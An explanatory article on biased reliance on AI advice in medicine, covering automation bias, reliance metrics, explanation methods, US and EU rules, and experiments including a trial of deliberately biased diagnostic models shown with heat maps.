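# How people take on bias from AI advice, and whether explanations prevent it

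## Biased reliance on AI advice and the case for explanations

Biased reliance on AI advice occurs when an AI system repeatedly makes the same error for one kind of case, and the people who use it adopt that error in their own decisions. AI advice here means any output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a ranking of job applicants, that a system shows to a person who then makes the final decision. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science study how people adopt these errors, and many have hoped that explanations would prevent it. An explanation is information that accompanies the advice and gives the reason for it. The field that produces explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

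Suppose an 83-year-old woman comes into hospital struggling to breathe. The doctor looks at her chest X-ray and suspects heart failure. An AI model then rates pneumonia as highly likely. Beside the rating is a heat map, a copy of the X-ray in which colour marks the parts that most affected the output, and the colour lies over her bones. The model is wrong because it rates pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and thin bones are a sign of age. A doctor who follows the model will treat an infection she does not have and leave her heart untreated.

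The patient is imaginary, but researchers have deliberately trained real models to make errors of this sort. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial of such models, in which heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the errors.

### Three meanings of "bias"

In a case like this, "bias" can mean three things. The model has a systematic bias because its error recurs for the same kind of patient, whereas a random error could affect any patient. The doctor may have a cognitive bias, a habit of thought that pulls judgement away from the evidence. If old patients as a group get worse diagnoses than young ones, there is a group disparity, a difference in accuracy or outcome between groups.

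Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist and co-senior author of the Michigan trial, gave an example of how a model's bias can lead to unequal care. Suppose that doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on their records can learn to associate being female with low risk, and will then give women scores that are too low. These scores cause harm only when someone relies on them, as when a busy doctor who tends to defer to scores sees a low one and does not order a heart scan. Over thousands of patients, women with heart failure then go home undiagnosed more often than men do, and the gap may be wider than in the old records.

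None of these steps is inevitable. A doctor who checks each score against the patient will catch some of the errors. A doctor who always defers to an AI that errs at random will make more mistakes, but not at any one group's expense. Hospitals can also treat groups unequally without AI. So evidence that people follow wrong advice is not evidence of a group disparity, and a fairness audit of a model does not show how people will use it.

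### Habits of the person who takes the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the system recommended it, such as prescribing antibiotics for heart failure. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not flag but that they would have found without the software.

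Anchoring is the tendency of people's final answers to stay close to the first answer they see. It can happen without a machine, and even when people don't believe the first answer is good. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 85%" before looking at the X-ray may settle on a figure below 85% that is still far higher than the one they would have reached without seeing that estimate first.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest. A doctor thinking of pneumonia may read a faint shadow at the base of the lung as infection and pay little attention to swollen ankles, which can be a sign of heart failure. A doctor already sure of heart failure may dismiss a correct AI warning that contradicts the diagnosis, or accept a wrong one because it supports it.

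Appropriation is a broader term for how a person takes an AI output into their own judgement. It becomes a problem when the person adopts the output's errors without examining them. The doctor on the ward might sincerely record in the notes, as a personal finding, that the shadow suggests pneumonia. Because the notes wouldn't mention the AI, a colleague who distrusts AI would have no reason to double-check the finding.

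Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person can trust a system greatly merely because it tends to agree with them, and that another may have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

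### Two rates and a worked example

Counting how often people agree with an AI does not show whether they rely on it appropriately, since they may have held the same opinion all along. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed a way round this. The person first answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. Only the cases in which exactly one of the two was right at the start go into the count, and they yield two rates:

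- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

An older method compares only the final answer with the advice. If a doctor and an AI start with the same wrong diagnosis and the doctor keeps it, the method counts this as overreliance, even though the AI may not have affected the doctor's decision. The newer method from Schemmer and colleagues excludes such cases. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that about half used the older method and ten used the newer one.

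The newer method, which measures RAIR and RSR, requires people to answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice, so these experiments may understate how much people rely on an AI whose answer is on the screen from the start. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, often on tasks that had little to do with their work.

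An invented example shows why both rates matter. Take 100 patients. A doctor alone would diagnose 70 of them correctly and the AI 80, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong in 6. In 24 cases the doctor is wrong and the AI right, so good advice could rescue the diagnosis. In 14 the doctor is right and the AI wrong, so bad advice could spoil it. If doctors never change an answer that the AI shares, the number of correct final diagnoses is

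56 + 24 × RAIR + 14 × RSR.

Suppose doctors switch to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 50% of the cases where only the doctor is right. They correct 18 wrong diagnoses and abandon 7 right ones, finishing with 81 right. That is 11 more than the doctors would get right alone, but only one more than the AI would.

If the AI also gives an explanation that is merely persuasive, doctors switch in 90% of cases whether the AI is right or wrong, and the total falls to 79, below what the AI would have scored alone. They agree with the AI more than before and might well report more trust in it. An explanation that helps them tell good advice from bad might instead raise switching to 85% where the AI is right and cut it to 30% where the AI is wrong, for a total of about 86.

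So far, the AI's 20 errors could have fallen on any of the patients. Suppose instead that they all fall in one group of 40, such as patients with dark skin. The AI is then right for only half of that group but for all of the other 60 patients. Without the AI, the doctor is right for 70% of each group.

| | Right, all 100 | Right, 60 other patients | Right, 40 affected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
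| Doctor alone | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| AI alone | 80 | 100% | 50% |
| Advice without explanation | 81 | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 79 | 97.0% | 52.0% |
| Advice with an explanation that separates good advice from bad | 86.2 | 95.5% | 72.3% |

Advice without an explanation raises the overall score by 11 diagnoses but leaves the affected patients worse off than they would be without the software. The persuasive explanation lowers their diagnostic accuracy almost to the AI's own. The good explanation returns it roughly to where it began, while everyone else gains about 25 points. If the affected group were smaller, with only 20 patients, and the AI were wrong about all of them, the good explanation would leave their accuracy at 49%.

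The doctor's and the AI's errors are unlikely to be independent, since a blurred X-ray is hard for both. If all 20 of the AI's errors fell among the doctor's 30, the AI's advice could correct only 10 of the doctor's errors and could not turn any right answer wrong. How much an explanation can help therefore depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap, as well as on the explanation itself.

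In experiments, explanations have affected the two rates differently in much this way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar cases led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on feature weights, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The intervals around both differences are wide (0.3 to 32.9% and 1.0 to 24.6%), so the direction of each difference is more certain than its size. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports an experiment in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

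### Kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. A doctor can read the rule directly in a short decision tree, or in a score that adds points for age and blood pressure. Most of the best-performing models are too complex for that, so developers apply a second method afterwards to approximately explain a particular output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, considers the distinction between built-in and after-the-fact explanations very important, because an approximation can be wrong about the model.

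Feature weights are numbers that show how much each input pushed the model's output up or down. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the weights, and they hold only near that case. Another method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of pneumonia at 20%. Its estimate is 50% if only the patient's old age is known, 30% if only the fever is known, and 70% if both are known. Age adds 30 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted after fever, so its weight is the average, 35. Fever adds 10 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted after age, so its weight is 15. The two weights add up to the 50-point difference between 20% and 70%.

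A heat map does something similar for an image. One way to make it is to cover a small patch, run the model again, note how far the output falls, and repeat across the whole picture. A faster way is to use the network's equations to calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes at each place. Both methods show where the influential pixels are, but the viewer has to work out what about them mattered. For example, colour over a rib could mean that the model's output was influenced by a fracture, an artefact, or signs of old age.

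An explanation by similar cases shows the doctor the training cases closest to the new one in the model's internal representation, along with their confirmed diagnoses. The doctor can then judge whether they resemble the new case in medically relevant ways.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the AI to give different advice. A program finds it by searching for the smallest change to the input that changes the output, usually with limits on what may change so that the result is not an impossible patient. For the woman on the ward, the explanation might be that at 79, with the same X-ray, the rating would have been heart failure. That would expose the faulty rule much more directly than colour over her bones, but only if the developers had let the search vary her age.

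Written reasons are the newest kind of explanation and the easiest to read. A language model writes a few sentences in support of the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an experiment on spotting fake reviews, gave ChatGPT a review together with the verdict, genuine or deceptive, and asked it to explain that verdict in under 50 words. An explanation produced this way argues for a conclusion the model was given. It need not reflect how the advice was reached, and the model would explain a wrong verdict as readily as a right one.

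Even the more technical methods give only partial access to a model. Hildt describes work by Shad and colleagues, who trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME marked some of the same brain regions across the networks, but others differed. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME's approximation may have been inconsistent, and a doctor with only one network and one coloured scan could not tell which.

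### The argument for explanations

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue for explanations from the doctor's side. In their example, a doctor prefers one treatment and the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor can see that reason, so she examines it as she would a colleague's argument. She may learn that people of that ethnicity more often carry a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and change her mind. Or she may find that the link is spurious in this patient and reject the advice, even if the model is right 95% of the time.

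Without the reason, she must either go against a system that is more accurate than she is or act against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues quote Kempt and Nagel, who say such a disagreement "is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". They add that doctors who keep weighing reasons keep their skills over time, which makes them better placed to notice when the machine is wrong. In support, they cite two sets of experiments from 2023, by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance, though not for every type of explanation or every subject.

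Underreliance on AI advice is another argument for explanations. Hildt recounts a trial in Copenhagen of a neural network that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it had identified more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster. In the live trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked alone, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts. The alerts came without explanations, and Amann and colleagues have suggested that explanations would have helped. Nobody has tested that, and the false alarms alone may have led the dispatchers to disregard the alerts.

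The two arguments require different things of an explanation. It may only need to be convincing to get dispatchers to act on good alerts. But for a doctor to reject a bad diagnosis, the explanation has to match what the model does and show the fault in a form she can recognise, and she then has to act on it. Lim and colleagues accept much of this. Their argument covers only explanations that closely match what the model does, and they leave open whether anyone can produce these for the most capable models. They offer the argument as one reason to prefer transparent AI, and one that greater accuracy could outweigh.

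Critics doubt that the doctor would know how to interpret the AI's reasons. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a patient, Hal, for whom an AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, giving heavy weight to the fact that he plays badminton. Playing badminton might be a proxy for something medically relevant, or its weight might be an accident of the training data, and the explanation doesn't show which. Lim and colleagues reply that this calls for better design and better training of doctors. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from one about explanations alone to one about explanations combined with training, which needs its own evidence.

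They are warier of reasons that a language model writes after the fact. They use "explanation" to mean how the system reached its output, and "justification" to mean an argument that the output is right. They compare a language model that justifies everything to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. The more skilled the rhetorician is, the less a patient learns from him. On this view, more fluently written reasons could make overreliance worse.

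### Explanations in US and EU rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device, based on the belief that a visible reason protects the user. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance from January 2026. A revision of 6 January replaced the 2022 version, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The version transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is dated 29 January and supersedes the 6 January text.

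Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data are behind it, whether those data represent the professional's own patients, and what validation studies found. It also recommends that the output identify anything missing or unusual in the current case.

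The FDA bases this reading partly on automation bias, which it defines as a tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and omission, and says the bias grows when there is no time to consider other information. Urgent uses therefore fail Criterion 4, however good the explanation. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside device regulation, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

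The X-ray model on the ward would not qualify either, because it analyses an image, and it would still be a device even if it came with a heat map. For software that does qualify, the FDA's recommendations are not binding and mostly concern what the professional can see. The FDA does not address whether professionals who see this information catch errors, beyond noting that some developers may need to run usability tests.

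Two articles of the European Union's AI Act address the matter. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The article does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with most other high-risk rules, largely because technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for these products where the older law gives equal protection.

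Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person harmed by a decision has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made it, covering the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system must be listed in Annex III, so the right does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The consolidated timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the right has applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear how useful the right is before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

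Consumer groups campaigned for this right. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken refusal of credit or a job if they do not know the reason for it. Such an explanation may help the applicant appeal, but it comes too late to keep the recruiter from following a bad score.

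## Radiologists and pathologists given wrong suggestions

An explanation can only prevent a misdiagnosis that wrong advice would otherwise have caused, so it matters how often wrong advice changes a doctor's answer. Radiologists and pathologists are good subjects for measuring this because they work from images. Researchers can show many of them the same case with a suggestion beside it, then compare their answers with an agreed one. In most of these experiments, the suggestion is a category or a number with little or no justification.

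### Mammograms read with a fictitious AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Broadly, a higher category means a stronger suspicion of cancer, and doctors use it to decide what to do next. The radiologists thought a new AI product was helping them, but the researchers had made up its suggestions. The suggestions were all right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table's figures for each group's average experience come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

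| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A gap between beginners and veterans appeared only when the AI was wrong, so a department whose AI is usually right could easily fail to notice which of its radiologists depend on it. Even the veterans misread more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Beginners were also more swayed by suggested categories that were too high, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, against 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the veterans.

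The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not measure the harm from wrong advice. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. If the beginners would have got 60% right alone, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

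Because the researchers invented the AI, they could choose which images it got wrong. A real model tends to err on unclear images, where the doctor may be unsure too. Researchers can attach a wrong category to a clear image that a doctor would have read correctly alone. This creates more chances for wrong advice to change a correct reading, but it should also make the errors easier to notice.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the 60-point gap between right and wrong suggestions takes 18 points off a beginner's overall accuracy (0.3 × 60). If the AI were wrong in 3% of cases and beginners followed it just as often, they would lose less than 2 points. But they might follow it more often, since a system that is almost never wrong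 gives them little reason to check. Sánchez also notes that no patient's health depended on these readings. Radiologists may take more care in a clinic. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not of how often this happens in practice.

The advice also included a heat map that readers could switch off, according to screenshots in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), a team that included some of the same researchers, gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms and asked them to assign a category to each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, a number the researchers kept low so that participants would not come to distrust the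 AI. Some participants could see only the suggestion, some could also open a heat map, and others could open both a heat map and a chart of the features behind the suggestion.

Overall, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference. However, the researchers split the 92 radiologists into seven groups and used some of them to test attitudes to AI rather than explanations, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

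AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with a different result. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of a real AI's suggestions by one category. The radiologists followed 35% of the altered suggestions without heat maps and about half as many with them. But the heat maps came in the last of three rounds, after the radiologists had practised with the AI, which may account for some of the improvement.

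### Real software, with and without

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

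Three of the radiologists had a year or less of experience with brain scans. They rated the harmless places as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with AI instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists gave 19 "certainly clear" ratings with or without AI. But the software also raised the share of real aneurysms that the beginners found from 69% to 100%. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on how much worse it is to miss an aneurysm than to order an unnecessary scan.

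Software can also lead people into errors of omission, where they miss something because the software didn't mark it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Where the software had missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

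False alarms did not mislead the same readers. On normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, they gave the all-clear more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%), possibly because the software put a score beside each mark and low scores reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the marks scored 35 and 10 out of 100, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious alone, and only two did with AI.

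### Estimates that move part of the way

An estimate on a continuous scale can move part of the way towards the advice, whereas a radiologist who picks a category either changes it or doesn't. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

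The experts made estimates for 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, for the same images with AI. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. Its estimate came with markings on the cells it had detected and with typical examples, so here too the experts had some explanation. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

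Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate counted if the expert had been on the correct side of the threshold when working alone, but was on the wrong side with advice from an AI that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or 7%. In another 29, correct advice fixed an expert's wrong answer. The AI therefore caused more wrong answers than it corrected about whether a sample had enough tumour cells, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

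The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right and could not have caused this kind of error. Relative self-reliance (RSR) excludes those cases, so the experts would look more easily misled by that measure. But some of the 38 changes may have been unrelated to the AI. An expert who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

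The researchers also modelled how far the experts moved towards the advice, using a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice

The weight *w* is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if she copies it. Suppose her own estimate is 20%, which is correct, the AI's is 40%, and *w* is 0.4. Her final estimate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28%. This is above the 25% threshold, so the case counts as automation bias even though she has not accepted the AI's figure. If the AI's estimate had been 30%, the same weight would have given a final estimate of 24%, and the case would not have counted.

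Fitted to all 560 estimates, the model gave a weight of 0.55 to the experts' own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. (The researchers let the two weights vary separately, so they need not add up to exactly 1.) Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but giving weight to advice can be sensible. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate average uses

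*w* = own error variance / (own error variance + AI error variance),

where the error variance is the average squared error. If the expert and the AI are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is twice the expert's, its variance is four times as large and the best weight is 0.2.

The experts did seem to give bad advice less weight. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own initial estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The difference may exaggerate how well they could tell good advice from bad, because they also looked at the image again. If a second look brought an expert closer to the truth, this would appear in the model as extra weight on whichever estimate had been closer.

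The averaging formula also shows why systematic bias is worse than random error. Random errors in the advice push some estimates up and others down. But if an AI overestimates by 20 points on every darkly stained slide, a weight of 0.44 on its advice pushes the experts' estimates up by about 9 points on all of those slides. An expert may think she has compromised sensibly and still take on almost half of the AI's bias.

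### Time pressure and experience

Wrong advice overturned a right answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But the experts gave the AI's advice more weight under the countdown. Without it, their own estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 with it. This shift fits the FDA's view that automation bias grows when people are short of time, although a ten-second timer is not much like the pressure of a long queue of samples.

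Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe. In the overturned cases, the average distance from the truth was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the distances varied widely. The researchers did not test it for significance.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (copying it), reliance fell by 0.06 from each of four experience bands to the next, or by 0.18 between those with under five years' experience and those with over fifteen. Only two participants had under five years' experience. People who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more, though agreeing with the AI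 might be what made them confident.

In Pesapane's experiment, too, the least experienced radiologists followed more of the wrong suggestions than the most experienced did (41.7% versus 30.0%) when they saw the suggestions without heat maps and before making their own reading. But each of those groups had only two members, and there were only five veterans in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and three in the one by Kim and colleagues.

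Larger experiments have not found the same pattern. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested 92 radiologists and found that experience made no significant difference to their errors. Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) and found that years of experience did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected them. But they measured the overall effect of AI, not just resistance to wrong advice. An experienced radiologist who relies less on an AI will reject more of its errors but also more of its good advice, so experience could affect both and still not predict the overall effect.

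### Advice from a machine and advice from a colleague

People might follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or just because it is advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a list of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as performing on a par with experts. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong.

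The label had no significant effect on accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had produced it. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Within each group, years of practice did not predict who would be misled.

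No group worked without advice, so some participants might have made the same mistakes unaided. Gaube and colleagues also counted every rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, whatever the physician proposed instead. These choices affect overall accuracy more than they affect the comparison between the two labels.

Some evidence suggests that people follow advice slightly more when it comes from a machine. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 222 physicians, using only correct advice. Physicians overall were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, but the difference was only 3 to 4% among radiologists and among other physicians, and it was not significant in either group alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which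 people moved about 30% of the way towards advice in general, and 45 to 54% of the way towards advice from algorithms. Those figures come from different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the label.

Most of the effect therefore seems to come from receiving advice of any kind, and anchoring on the first answer seen is probably only part of it. Pesapane's team showed radiologists some of the AI's suggestions before their own reading and others after it. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions in 36% of cases when the suggestions came first, and in 34% when they had already given an opinion. Six readers are too few to rule out a modest difference. Still, the similar rates suggest that the radiologists were giving weight to another opinion, as in the averaging model, more than anchoring on the first answer.

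The label experiments could not capture every difference between software and a colleague, because Dr Johnson's advice, like software's, appeared automatically beside the X-ray, and the physician could not ask questions. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and the two can then discuss it. Software may also examine every scan, so a scan without marks can look as if it has passed a check. That may be why the readers in Chen's experiment missed cancers that they could find alone.

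Doctors can defer to software even when they don't believe it. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings because of possible legal consequences, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that AI findings unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify disagreeing. Better explanations of the advice would do little to prevent this kind of deference, because these radiologists already think the advice is wrong.

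A model's systematic bias also affects more people than a radiologist's blind spot, which misleads only the colleagues who ask that radiologist for an opinion. Those colleagues can ask someone else next time, but everyone who uses the model gets the same wrong answer, so a second opinion from another user may contain the same error.

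## Hospital doctors shown a biased model with heat maps

Doctors might discount a systematically biased model's advice if they could see what caused the bias, whereas radiologists who follow scattered wrong suggestions have no pattern to discover. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, December 2023). They built models with known biases and gave half of the participants heat maps that showed something was wrong with the model.

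The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They took an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023, in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Each read up to nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one.

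The first two vignettes had no AI ratings and served as a baseline. The next six included an AI model's rating for each of the three diseases. In three of these, the ratings came from a standard model that was reasonably accurate, and in the other three, one of the ratings came from a biased model. The ninth vignette included a hypothetical colleague's opinion. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

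### The planted biases

Each clinician met only one of three biases, which the trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes:

- A model that always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- A model that always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity.
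- A model that always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a certain processing filter to the X-ray.

Old age and obesity do make pneumonia and heart failure more common, so a good model could give them some weight, but these models treated them as sufficient for a diagnosis. The filter has nothing to do with the patient, but real software has had a similar fault. Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a model for detecting hip fractures relied on which type of scanner had taken the image.

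According to a University of Michigan caption, the researchers trained the biased "pneumonia" model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia rating. On one X-ray, its heat map coloured the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia coloured the left lung. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the biased models' maps obvious because they coloured only areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the ratings.

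### Accuracy with and without heat maps

The table gives the share of all the clinicians' assessments that were correct. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| AI advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
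| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Guessing yes or no at random would be right half of the time, so the biased ratings removed about half of clinicians' advantage over guessing. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This was expected, since each bias could only add a disease. In a real hospital, such a false diagnosis could lead to needless antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

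With heat maps, clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead of 11.3. The difference is 2.3 points (the figures are rounded), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it is not distinguishable from zero. The interval rules out the hoped-for full recovery of the lost accuracy. But heat maps could have recovered over half of the loss or made it slightly worse, and the trial was too small to tell.

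The heat maps had a similarly small effect on good advice, adding 1.5 points to the gain from the standard model. They probably changed few decisions, whether the advice was good or bad. If they had made the AI more persuasive, they should have helped when it was right and harmed when it was wrong. The benefit with the biased models should have been large if they had helped clinicians tell good ratings from bad. An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, which the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable, had a similar result. AI predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

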